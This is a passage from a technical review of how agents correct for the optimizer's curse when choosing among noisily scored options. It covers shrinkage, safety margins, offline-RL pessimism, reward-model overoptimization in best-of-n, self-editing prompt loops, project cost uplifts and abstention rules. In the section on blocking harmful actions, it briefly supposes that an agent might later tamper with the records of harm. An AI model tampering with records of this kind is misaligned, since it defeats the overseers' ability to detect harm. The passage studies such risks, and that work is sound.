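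Neither number is the right margin for deciding. For a default worth d, the threshold for accepting an option is d + (d − μ) σ²/τ². If the default in the running example is a current system worth 1.5, the threshold is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.0 for any number of options. An agent that used the forecasting corrections would instead accept scores above 2.23 with 4 options, 2.75 with 16 and 3.5 with 256. With 4 options it might accept a score of 2.5, which is worth only 1.25, less than the default, and with 256 it might reject a score of 3.2, which is worth 1.6, more than the default.

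The two margins differ because they average over different cases. The forecasting margin is the typical overshoot of the top score among N options, and that score rises with N. The decision depends only on the overshoot at the break-even score, where the option is worth as much as the default, and adding options doesn't change that score. Shrinkage works for both forecasting and deciding with one calculation, because it subtracts more from higher scores.

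Tian and colleagues, whose loop edits agent harnesses, use fixed thresholds both to compare scores and to accept edits. When they compare two averages of four runs each, they treat any difference below 0.035 as noise. That is about two standard errors, which suits a comparison chosen in advance. The best of many candidates scored once each could be overestimated by more than that, so they measured three such series again with more runs. Their margin for accepting edits is negative, so the loop can keep an edit even if the score falls by up to 0.02, provided that certain failure rates don't worsen much. Of the 26 edits for the smaller model, 18 passed. A rule this lenient makes sense if edits tend to help, but it would do damage in Hu and Tang's loops, where most rewrites did harm.

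### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Scaled margins have their best-developed theory in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try anything new. An agent that can experiment often adds a bonus to the value of actions it has rarely tried, as Monte Carlo tree search does. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, reverse the sign and subtract the bonus as a penalty:

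value of action = predicted reward + predicted value of next situation − penalty

The penalty has to be a valid error bound, meaning that with high probability no estimate is off by more than its own penalty. For a single decision, a short argument then limits the regret. Write Γ for the penalty:

value of chosen ≥ score of chosen − Γ of chosen ≥ score of best − Γ of best ≥ value of best − 2 × Γ of best

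The first and last steps hold because the errors are within their bounds, and the middle step holds because the agent picked the highest lower bound. So regret is at most twice the penalty of the best option, however badly the agent has measured the others. If the agent had picked the highest score, the limit would be the penalty of the best option plus that of the chosen one, and the agent might have almost no data on the chosen one.

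Suppose the records contain 100 trials of an action worth 1 and one trial each of 100 actions worth 0, all with a noise standard deviation of 1. The highest average almost always belongs to a worthless action. If the agent subtracts three standard errors from each average, the good action is left with about 0.7. A worthless action must average above 3.7 to be chosen, and the chance that any of the 100 does is about 1%.

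Jin and colleagues call the attraction of such poorly tested actions "spurious correlation", and prove that a valid penalty removes its contribution to regret in problems with many steps as well. The remaining regret comes from uncertainty about the best actions themselves. For a class of problems with linear structure, they prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. They assume that the data come from the environment in which the agent will act, but not that the data cover every action well.

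A worst-case guarantee needs wider margins than a good average result because it must hold for all options at once. If 16 independent intervals each contain their true value 95% of the time, all 16 do so together only 44% of the time. To reach 95% for the whole set, each interval must extend 2.95 standard deviations on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. This margin therefore grows with the number of options, N, unlike the Bayes threshold, which relies on a prior.

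Wide penalties also have a drawback, because a pessimistic agent avoids poorly recorded actions even if their true value might be high (*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Some of this caution is unnecessary. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares a penalty based on the largest possible total reward with one based on the observed variance, and calls the first "overly pessimistic". If totals can range from 0 to 20 but usually vary by about 1, then after 100 trials the first penalty is about 2 and the second about 0.1, ignoring constants and smaller terms.

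### Penalizing unfamiliar answers in best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling has no trial counts from which to calculate a penalty, because each answer is new. *From Curiosity to Caution* uses prediction error instead. Some reinforcement learning agents get a "curiosity" bonus for reaching situations that a small network predicts badly, since those are probably new. The paper's method, called caution, subtracts the prediction error from each answer's score.

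1. The method takes the internal features that a frozen reward model computes for each answer in its first 10 layers.
2. It trains a smaller network to predict those features, using ordinary answers from the language model. The training needs no labels for right and wrong.
3. For each new answer, it measures the squared error of the prediction. A large error suggests an answer unlike the training answers, where the reward model is less trustworthy.
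4. It subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and returns the answer with the highest result.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K problems. BigBench-Hard is a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone, best N | Reward model alone, N = 512 | With penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
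|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline at large N, and the combined score did better than the reward model alone at its best N. On the other two benchmarks, the combined score at 512 answers did worse than the reward model alone at its best N, though a user would have to find that N first.

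The results in the last column suggest that the penalty does more than provide a safety margin. Choosing the most familiar answer, without a reward model, came within a point of the combined score on GSM8K and beat it on the other two benchmarks. In a separate test of different weights on GSM8K, the best setting put 80% on the penalty. Familiar answers tend to follow the required format, while high-scoring wrong answers in the paper's examples often left out the required final line. Part of the gain may come from filtering out these wrong answers, but the paper doesn't include a simple format check as a baseline.

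The prediction error also depends on the predictor's design. Larger predictors reproduced the features more accurately but gave lower final accuracies (78.4% to 80.2%) than smaller ones (81.3% to 82.2%). According to the paper, a predictor can also become good at reproducing unfamiliar answers, so its error no longer shows that they are unfamiliar. When the predictor's target was a random network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy at 512 answers never exceeded 74.9%.

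The paper also proves that caution beats plain best-of-n in a simplified model. Its main assumptions are as follows.

- Each answer is a list of numerical features drawn from a normal distribution, and both the true reward and the learned reward are weighted sums of them.
- The two rewards agree on answers within a smaller "familiar" subspace. The true reward depends only on features in that subspace, while the learned reward also responds to features outside it.
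- The predictor trains only on answers inside the subspace, so its error measures how far an answer lies outside it.
- The penalty is strong enough to outweigh the learned reward's response to those outside features.

Under these assumptions, the value of the best available answer keeps rising with N, but caution falls short of it by an amount that doesn't grow. Plain best-of-N always gets the same fraction of that value, which is 71% if the misleading part of the learned reward varies as much as the true reward, as in the running example.

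But plain best-of-n never gets worse with more answers in this model, so the theorem doesn't explain how caution prevented a decline in the experiments. The training assumption also doesn't match the experiments, where the predictor was trained on the language model's ordinary answers, the same kind it later evaluated.

### Fixed allowances for public projects

Governments have used fixed margins for decades because planners tend to underestimate project costs. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to assessing public spending, requires planners to raise their estimates of cost and duration and lower their estimates of benefits. It says each organisation should base these adjustments on the average error of its own past forecasts, but allows generic percentages for organisations without such records.

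The generic values come from a study of past overruns by the consultancy Mott MacDonald (2002). HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives capital cost uplifts of 24% for standard buildings, 51% for non-standard buildings, 44% for standard civil engineering, 66% for non-standard civil engineering, and 200% for equipment and development. These "upper" values, as the guidance calls them, are historical averages, and some projects overran by more. Planners start from the value for their project type and reduce it as they deal with specific risks.

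HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) still uses the 66% figure. In one example, a non-standard civil engineering project with an estimated cost of £100 million gets an uplift of £66 million. The planners then spend £10 million to prevent a risk that would have cost £30 million, which raises the estimate to £110 million and lowers the uplift to £36 million.

Uplifts can change the order of costs between projects of different types, but not among projects of the same type. A standard building estimated at £100 million becomes £124 million, while a non-standard civil engineering project estimated at £80 million becomes £133 million. Since the averages come from projects that went ahead, they include any overestimation caused by selection as well as the planners' optimism, and don't show how much comes from each.

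De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, in *Optimism Bias Study*, checked the uplifts against 2,050 British rail projects for the Department for Transport.

| Stage of the project | Earlier uplift | Recommended uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the output | 66% | 64% |
| Feasibility | 50% | 64% |
| Choosing an option | 40% | 18% |
| Developing that option | 18% | 9% |
| Detailed design | 6% | 4% |

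The biggest change, from 40% to 18%, is partly due to a change of method. The earlier uplift applied to the most likely cost, while the new one applies to the average from a risk simulation, which is usually higher already. In its summary of the study, the Department for Transport said the existing uplifts and contingencies together had been reasonably accurate, with final costs 7% higher on average.

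De Reyck and colleagues advise against adding the uplift to a project's own budget, because managers may then spend it. They recommend using it to test whether a project would still be worthwhile at the higher cost and holding any reserve centrally. The 2026 *Green Book* likewise says that projects should not usually receive the money directly.

A later review, *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), shows how much a single average leaves out. It measured overruns against the estimate made at final approval.

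| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 355 | 30% | 19% | 60% |
| Roads | 977 | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Buildings | 149 | 44% | 13% | 84% |
| IT | 5,303 | 42% | 0% | 50% |

A 42% uplift would be too high for more than half of the IT projects and far too low for the worst. It could still be right for forecasting the total cost of many projects, but not for setting a limit that one project will probably stay within. The review also found that mainly the extreme overruns shrink as projects progress, so scaling down one average uplift at every stage misses much of the change.

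The review cites evidence from hydropower, construction and wind farms that forecasts based on past projects are more accurate than conventional ones, but only if those projects are similar, large and numerous enough. It puts the useful minimum at 20 to 30 projects. Most of the rail records it examined covered small jobs with a median cost of £650,000, so it recommends De Reyck and colleagues' uplifts only for maintenance and enhancement work, which it suggests defining as projects under £7 million.

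### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

Both kinds of margin depend on an estimate of the noise standard deviation, and the Bayes threshold depends on the square of that estimate. If the true standard deviation is 4 but the agent estimates it as 2, the margin in the earlier example drops from 8 to 2. The agent would then accept an option that scores 5, although its expected value is −0.6.

With scaled margins, the selection also favours options whose noise the agent has underestimated, so the optimizer's curse affects noise estimates even when they are right on average. Suppose 16 options are all worth zero and have a noise standard deviation of 1, but the agent estimates each standard deviation as 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. It subtracts two estimated standard deviations from each score and picks the option with the highest resulting lower bound. The winner is nearly always an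 option whose noise the agent underestimated, and its lower bound averages 0.41, although its true value is zero. With correct noise estimates, the winner's lower bound would average −0.23.

People make similar mistakes. De Reyck and colleagues found that rail costs still exceeded the averages from risk simulations, and suggested that the planners' cost ranges were too narrow. They recommended fixing those ranges before relying on simulations instead of uplifts.

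A margin based on disagreement between models doesn't cover mistakes that all the models share, as in the earlier example of choosing a dose. A fixed margin based on past outcomes can cover such mistakes on average, because the record includes them, but it doesn't show which option is affected.

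## Abstention: keeping the default, asking or measuring again

An agent abstains when it turns down its top-ranked option and does something else, such as keeping the current system, asking a person or measuring again. A safety margin alone doesn't make an agent abstain, because the agent can subtract a margin from every estimate and still take the highest result. It also needs a fallback whose value it knows at least roughly, and a rule for when to use that fallback.

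### A threshold from two costs

The standard rule comes from classification and is known as Chow's rule, after Chow's 1970 paper. Suppose a wrong answer costs e, abstaining costs c and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs (1 − p)e on average. The agent should therefore answer only if

(1 − p) e < c, which means p > 1 − c/e

If a wrong answer costs $100 and passing the question to a person costs $20, the agent should answer when it is more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) applies this rule to a yes-or-no question with the same cost ratio. The agent says yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, says no if it is below 20%, and abstains in between. It says yes at both 88% and 96%, so it needs accurate probabilities only near the thresholds. In the general rule from *Optimal strategies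 for reject option classifiers* (2021), the agent finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and abstains if that loss exceeds the cost of abstaining.

When options have values instead of being right or wrong, the same reasoning gives the Bayes threshold from the previous section.

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when they are wrong, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Suppose an agent gives some answers an 85% probability of being right, but only 75% of them are. Under the rule, the agent accepts these answers at an average cost of $25 each, although abstaining costs $20. An agent that writes many answers and keeps the one with the highest stated probability is especially likely to make this mistake.

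### Acting only with statistical assurance

An agent without a trustworthy prior can require strong evidence before it leaves the default. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents such a method for policies, which are rules for choosing actions.

1. The user sets a baseline, usually the current policy's performance, and an error rate δ, such as 5%.
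2. The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded data to search for one candidate policy.
3. It uses the rest to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance. Because the old policy produced these data, the algorithm uses a form of the inverse probability weighting from the refugee study.
4. If the bound reaches the baseline, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays.

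The probability of returning a policy worse than the baseline is at most δ, but the share of returned policies that are worse can be much higher. Suppose δ is 5% and nine candidates in ten are worse than the baseline. If 5% of those pass and half of the good ones pass, then 47% of the policies that pass are worse than the baseline.

The strictest version of the bound also needs a lot of data. In a simulation where a car must climb out of a valley, it produced an improvement from 900 recorded runs, while a version based on an approximation could do so with as few as 50.

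The guarantee covers one round. The 2015 paper gave 2δ as the upper bound on the chance of at least one bad policy over k rounds, but Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. At δ = 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so it no longer limits the risk.

For repeated use, Thomas and colleagues recommended a version that reuses earlier test data, which breaks an assumption of the proof. Its measured error rate still stayed below 0.6% in all three of their test problems. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that, in general, breaking a theorem's assumptions removes the guarantee but doesn't make the conclusion false.

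### Betting on each change

Agents that edit their own prompts usually keep any change that raises their score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces this rule with a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test runs the old and new prompts on the same items and ignores items that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of its current wealth on the new prompt at each remaining item. A win for the new prompt multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The agent adopts the change if the wealth reaches 20.

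If the new prompt is no better, each bet is at best fair, so the average wealth never rises above 1. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the agent checks. Tests with this property are called anytime-valid.

The test easily misses small improvements. To pass, a new prompt needs at least eight wins without a loss, or ten wins with one loss. If it wins fewer than about 63% of the items on which the prompts differ, the test's wealth tends to shrink, so testing more items doesn't help.

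In one set of experiments, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, and the agent could make a large gain by removing it. The usual rule, which keeps every apparent improvement, made about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% brought no real gain. PACE made only the one useful change. In another set, where no large gain was available, the usual rule made 13 to 21 changes per run and PACE made fewer than one. The smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy under the usual rule.

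An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did about as well as PACE. These experiments also had either one gain of more than 50 points or almost no gain. When the planted gain was 18 points, PACE captured 14 and the usual rule captured all 18. Stricter rules may therefore help less in loops like Hu and Tang's, where they did not improve whole runs.

PACE limits the error for each change, and its proof doesn't cover a proposer that learns from the same reused items. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance of even one false change in a whole run. The agent fixes each candidate before seeing fresh test data, and the k-th test gets an error rate of

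δ / (k(k + 1))

These rates add up to at most δ however long the run is. With δ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5% and the tenth gets 0.045%. In one of their calculations, a test had a 29% chance of detecting a small real gain at the 5% level but less than a 5% chance at the tenth test's level.

In 2,000 simulated runs that tuned a numerical method, adopting changes after a quick screening led to at least one false change in 76.5% of runs. With the error budget, no run adopted a false change, and final performance rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took about nine times as many evaluations. Testing every change at a plain 5% level did equally well with fewer evaluations. In four other simulated settings, the budget led to fewer false changes than plain 5% tests, but also to lower final performance. Almost all the false changes it prevented would have had no effect.

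### Choosing a policy whose gain can be shown

A good policy can still fail such a test because the data contain too little evidence about it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, account for the later test when choosing a policy. They calculate the best available trade-offs between a policy's expected gain and its expected z-score, the gain divided by its standard error.

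They tested this on data from a trial in which about 680,000 pharmacy patients had been randomly assigned one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, or no message. A model predicted that sending each patient their best message would raise vaccinations by 20%. On held-out patients, the estimated increase was 3.5% and not statistically significant. Few patients had happened to receive the message the policy would have chosen, so this estimate was very noisy.

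A policy that still chose at random among several messages for about half the patients had a similar estimated gain, but this gain was significant at the 95% level. Another policy randomized for every patient, and its estimated gain was half as large but significant at the 99% level. The model's predictions for these policies were still far too high, so the method makes gains easier to demonstrate but doesn't correct the predictions.

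Bastani and colleagues identify the two policies by their results on the held-out patients. If they also used those results to choose the two from the many policies they evaluated, the stated confidence levels are too high.

### Testing the winner of many

A guarantee for one candidate fixed in advance doesn't apply to the best of many, because every extra candidate is another chance for a bad one to pass.

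Confidence bounds have the same problem. In the running example, a lower bound set 1.64 below an option's score is too high 5% of the time if the agent picked the option before seeing the scores. If the agent picked the highest-scoring of 16 options, the bound is too high 31% of the time.

The guarantee holds again if the agent chooses an option first and then tests only that option on fresh data. The fresh data must not influence the choice in any way. *StepCOPS* (2026), a method for certifying a language-model policy chosen from several, requires the user to fix the candidates, scoring method, settings and tie-breaking rule before looking at the calibration data.

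Correcting for the number of options needs no new data. Dividing the 5% error rate by 16 moves the lower bound to 2.73 below the score, and the bound then exceeds the winner's true value only 3.4% of the time. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives simultaneous intervals like these for routers, programs that send each question to one of several language models. The user can pick the best router after the test if all the routers were fixed beforehand.

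Both remedies give weak evidence in the running example. The winner is worth 1.25 on average, but its corrected bound averages −0.23 and a bound from one fresh measurement averages −0.39.

Conformal prediction builds intervals from past errors without assuming a particular distribution. It finds the error size that 95% of cases with known outcomes stayed within, then extends an interval that far on each side of every new prediction. The 95% coverage guarantee holds on average over all cases, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that coverage can be far lower for cases selected as interesting. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug-discovery data set in which over 30% of the predictions that a compound was active were wrong, although the intended error rate was 1%.

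Jin and Ren correct this by using only past cases that the agent would also have selected. When the agent picks the top-scoring of 16 options, these are the past cases that score higher than the other 15. On average, about 118 of 1,000 past cases would qualify. Their errors are typical of winning scores, so an interval based on them has the promised coverage for winners. The past cases must come from the same population as the new options, and enough of them must score near the top, or the interval can become too wide to be useful.

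Choosing between intervals is also a form of selection. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) shows that reporting the smallest of several valid prediction sets can invalidate its coverage guarantee, and restores the guarantee by limiting how strongly the choice depends on the data.

An agent that picks the boldest policy whose estimated risk looks acceptable favours policies whose risk it has underestimated. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by moving only part of the way from a safe policy to the new one, capping how much more likely any action can become. The method starts with the cap at its safest setting and raises it, stopping before the estimated risk plus an allowance exceeds the limit. It therefore can't skip past a setting that looks unsafe to reach a bolder one that looks safe by luck.

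### When another measurement is worth its cost

Measuring again pays only if the result might change the decision. In the running example, the posterior variance of an option is ½ after one measurement and ⅓ after two. Before the second measurement, the agent can therefore expect its posterior mean to move by a random amount with standard deviation

s = √(½ − ⅓) = 0.41

Suppose the option is being compared with an alternative of known value, and the two differ by an amount g. With u = g/s, the expected gain from measuring before choosing is

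s [φ(u) − u Φ(−u)]

With 16 options, the top four scores are typically about 2.50, 1.82, 1.40 and 1.08, so the posterior means of those options are 1.25, 0.91, 0.70 and 0.54. If the default is worth 1.5, it is better than all four estimates, and the agent would keep it without further evidence. One more measurement of the top option has an expected gain of 0.07, because that option may turn out to be better than the default. The table gives the expected gain from several plans, before subtracting the cost of measuring.

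| Extra measurements | Default worth 1.5 | No default, must choose an option |
|---|---|---|
| Top option once | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Top option twice | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Top two options once each | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Top four options once each | 0.08 | 0.14 |

If an agent has a good default, it does best to use a second measurement on the top option again, since the others are unlikely to beat 1.5. Without a good default, it does better to measure the runner-up. If each measurement reduces the payoff by 0.03, an agent that must choose an option does best by measuring the top two once each, because measuring all four adds less value than the extra measurements take away.

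If the top score had been 5.0, its posterior mean would be 2.5 and another measurement would add only about 0.001 over the default. Repeating a measurement is also useless if the scorer makes the same error every time.

### Asking a person

Asking a person is like taking an accurate measurement that uses up someone's time. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls, one of them metal, the robot should ask which bowl they mean.

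In KnowNo, a language model lists four next steps for a robot, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a confidence, and the system keeps every option above a threshold. It sets the threshold with conformal prediction, using 400 example situations with known right answers, so that the right option stays in the set at a chosen rate, such as 85%. The robot acts if one option remains and otherwise asks for help. In experiments with simulated and real robots, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods it was compared with.

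The guarantee assumes that new situations resemble the examples and that the person answers correctly. The success rate it guarantees is an average over all situations, including those where the robot asks. If the robot asked in half of them and always succeeded there, it could fail in 30% of the situations where it acted alone and still succeed in 85% overall. An agent that needs a guarantee for its unaided actions has to use a method that accounts for how those situations were selected, such as Jin and Ren's.

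### Blocking actions that might cause harm

An agent can also abstain based on the risk of harm instead of expected value. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose blocking an action if a cautious upper bound on its probability of harm is too high. They compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory of the world. The highest risk that any member predicts is at least as high as the risk the right member predicts, even if the majority is wrong.

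One method ranks theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.60 |

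The average probability of harm is about 0.02. With α = 0.05, the method drops the third theory and the bound is also 0.02. With α = 0.01, it keeps the third theory and the bound is 0.60. If the limit were 0.05, only the smaller α would block the action.

If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the method never drops the true theory. The bound then holds for every action at every time, so an agent can search for the best action without invalidating the bound. The proof assumes that the true theory has a prior probability above zero and that the agent calculates the posterior exactly.

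The guarantee can require extreme caution: with 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, α must be below 0.00005. Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulated game with 1,024 possible reward rules, where a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. With a small α, the method blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the probability of harm over all theories.

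Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among six open problems. Others include calculating the posterior for realistic theories, quickly finding the most alarming plausible theory, and turning a plain-language description of harm into something that can be assigned a probability. Past data also can't distinguish a theory about harm from one about recorded harm if the records have been accurate. An agent might later tamper with the records, and the two theories would then make different predictions.

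In practice a neural network would have to estimate the bound, and its errors would bring back the optimizer's curse. An agent searching for high-value actions that pass the check would tend to find those whose risk the network underestimates.

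## The three remedies applied to the same decision

When every score is equally noisy, shrinkage, margins and abstention each set a cutoff that the top option's score must exceed before the agent takes it instead of the default. The comparison here uses the running example, with 16 options and both standard deviations equal to 1, and sets the default's value at 1.0.

- An agent that takes scores at face value accepts any top score above 1.0.
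- An agent that uses the posterior mean halves the score first, so it accepts scores above 2.0.
- The fixed margin that gives the highest expected value is 1.0 for this default, so its cutoff is also 2.0.
- An agent may instead demand a 95% probability that the option beats the default. The posterior standard deviation is 0.71, so half the score must exceed 1 + 1.645 × 0.707 = 2.16, which puts the cutoff at 4.33.

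The top score exceeds a cutoff t with probability 1 − Φ(t/√2)^16. For a cutoff of 2.0, that is 1 − 0.921^16, or 0.73. A top option that passes is worth 1.41 on average, and the agent gets 1.0 otherwise, so its overall average is 0.73 × 1.41 + 0.27 × 1.0 = 1.30.

| Rule | Cutoff | How often it acts | Forecast when it acts | True value when it acts | Disappointment | True value over all decisions |
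|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | 1.0 | 99% | 2.52 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Posterior mean | 2.0 | 73% | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Fixed margin of 1.0 | 2.0 | 73% | 1.82 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 1.30 |
| 95% probability | 4.33 | 2% | 2.36 | 2.36 | 0 | 1.02 |

An agent that knew every true value would average 1.78, and one that never acted would get 1.0.

Taking scores at face value loses only 0.04 here, because the top-ranked option is worth 1.25 on average and is usually the right choice. If the default were worth 1.5, taking scores at face value would yield 1.32, less than the 1.5 from never acting, while choosing by posterior mean would yield 1.56.

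The 95% rule loses nearly all the available gain. It rejects a score of 3.0, although an option with that score is worth 1.5 on average and has a 76% chance of beating the default. But only 3% of the actions it allows turn out worse than the default, compared with 30% for the posterior mean and 38% for face value.

A significance test at the 5% level ignores the prior and is much looser. It accepts any score above 2.64, although an action that scores 2.64 has only a 68% chance of beating the default.

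### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table shows the average true value over all decisions and, in brackets, the share of decisions in which the agent acts. In the last row, each unit by which an accepted option falls short of the default counts as ten units.

| Change | Face value | Posterior mean | Fixed margin of 1.0 | 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 (99%) | 1.30 (73%) | 1.30 (73%) | 1.02 (2%) |
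| Unequal noise | 0.85 (99%) | 1.38 (71%) | 0.88 (86%) | 1.21 (19%) |
| Prior too wide | 1.26 (99%) | 1.26 (98%) | 1.30 (73%) | 1.21 (30%) |
| All scores 1 too high | 1.25 (100%) | 1.26 (99%) | 1.26 (99%) | 1.13 (14%) |
| Shortfalls count tenfold | −0.57 (99%) | 0.37 (73%) | 0.37 (73%) | 1.02 (2%) |

**Unequal noise** hurts the fixed margin most. Here eight options have a noise standard deviation of 2 and the other eight have 0.5, and the agent knows which is which. The highest score usually belongs to a noisy option, and subtracting the same amount from every score leaves that option on top. A larger margin hardly helps. When the top score is below about 5, the option is worth less than the default on average, so the best fixed margin is about 4, and it yields only 1.02. The posterior mean does better than before because it can rely on the eight precise scores. The 95% rule also does better,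 because a precise score can pass it without being extreme.

If the prior is too wide, using the posterior mean is much like taking scores at face value. An agent that assumes a standard deviation of 3, as in the earlier example, accepts any score above 1.11. It loses only 0.04 in value, but its forecasts are 1.01 too high. A margin of 1.0 taken from past results would not change, but one calculated from the same wrong prior would drop to 0.11.

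This mistake raises the average value obtained under the 95% rule, because the rule was far too strict for an agent that wants the highest average. But 17% of the actions it selects now turn out worse than the default, which is more than the rule is meant to allow.

A prior that is too narrow loses more value. If the agent assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 and uses the posterior mean, it accepts only scores above 5, so it acts in 0.3% of decisions and gets barely more value than the default.

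An error that raises every option's score by the same amount effectively lowers every cutoff by that amount. If all scores are 1 too high, an agent using the posterior mean accepts options it should reject, and its forecasts are 0.5 too high. If all scores were 1 too low, the agent would miss good options and get 1.18, losing more than it does when scores are too high.

An agent that knows such errors occur can correct for most of this one. Hu and Tang derive the posterior mean for options that share a random error:

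expected true value = μ + r (score − average score) + w (average score − μ)

Here r is the reliability calculated from each option's own noise, and w = τ² / (τ² + own noise variance + N × shared noise variance). If the shared error also has a standard deviation of 1, r is ½ and w is 1/18. The formula gives little weight to the average of the 16 scores because a high average is much more likely to come from the shared error than from 16 options that happen to have high true values. When all the scores are 1 too high, the forecast is only 0.06 too high instead of 0.5.

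### When the 95% rule is the right one

**Costly mistakes** reverse the order of the rules. To find the cutoff for any weight K on shortfalls, let z be the number of posterior standard deviations by which an option's posterior mean exceeds the default. An agent that weighs gains against K times the shortfalls should accept the option if

K < 1 + z / (φ(z) − zΦ(−z))

With K = 1, the agent should accept the option whenever z is positive, which is the posterior-mean rule. With K = 10, z must exceed 0.90, so the option needs an 82% chance of beating the default and a score above 3.28. This rule accepts the option in 15% of decisions, and its value after the tenfold penalty is 1.08, compared with 1.02 for the 95% rule. The 95% rule is best when K is about 80.

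The ratio is lower if every wrong act loses the same amount and every right act gains the same amount. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, the agent should then require 95% confidence that an act is right when a wrong act loses 19 times what a right one gains. An irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of some data, could easily meet that condition, but trying a new prompt that the agent can withdraw the next day probably would not.

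Conventional significance tests imply similarly lopsided weights. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of how to turn evidence into policy, describes a result by Tetenov for a planner who has no prior and wants to limit worst-case regret. A one-sided test at the 5% level is this planner's best rule if regret from a wrong adoption counts about 102 times as much as regret from a missed improvement. For a test at the 1% level, the ratio is about 970.

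*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives an example of the regret such a test can cause when the weights are equal. A new treatment for a usually fatal cancer might lengthen average life span by four years or shorten it by two thirds of a year. When the new treatment is better, a conventional test rejects it 20% of the time, so the maximum regret is 0.8 years. A test with a 20% chance of wrongly adopting the treatment and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it has a maximum regret of 0.2 years.

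If the agent can take a second measurement, it needs two cutoffs for the first one instead of a single cutoff. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) proves this for a planner with the same kind of weighted regret. The planner rejects below the lower cutoff and adopts above the upper one. If the first result falls in between, the planner gathers more evidence and applies a single cutoff to the combined results.

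### Corrections that do without a prior

Statisticians have other ways to correct a winner's estimate, most of which need no assumptions about how true values vary. Berman and colleagues compared several of them in simulated experiments.

**Cross-fitting** applies the double estimator, choosing an option with one half of the data and estimating its value with the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. In the running example, the result is on average 0.23 below the true value of the option that ranks first on all the data, because options chosen with only half the data tend to be worse. If all the options are equally good, the estimate is correct on average.

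Its usual confidence interval is too narrow in that case. A lucky result for one option in the first half makes that option more likely to win the first half, and also raises its estimate if it wins the second half. Berman and colleagues show that for two equal options this gives the two estimates a correlation of 1/π, or 0.32. The variance of their average is then 32% larger than the standard formula assumes, so a nominal 95% interval would cover the true value about 91% of the time.

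**The bootstrap** draws many new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and picks the option with the highest average in each. For each sample, it calculates how much the winner's average exceeds its average in the original data. It then subtracts the mean of these differences from the original winner's estimate.

The bootstrap corrects too little when options are close, because it resamples as if the observed gap between them were real. With two equally good options and a noise standard deviation of 1, the overestimation is 0.56, but the bootstrap subtracts only 0.40 on average. Drawing smaller samples makes the correction larger, but it can then overshoot, as Berman and colleagues found when they drew about N^0.45 of N observations (7 out of 100).

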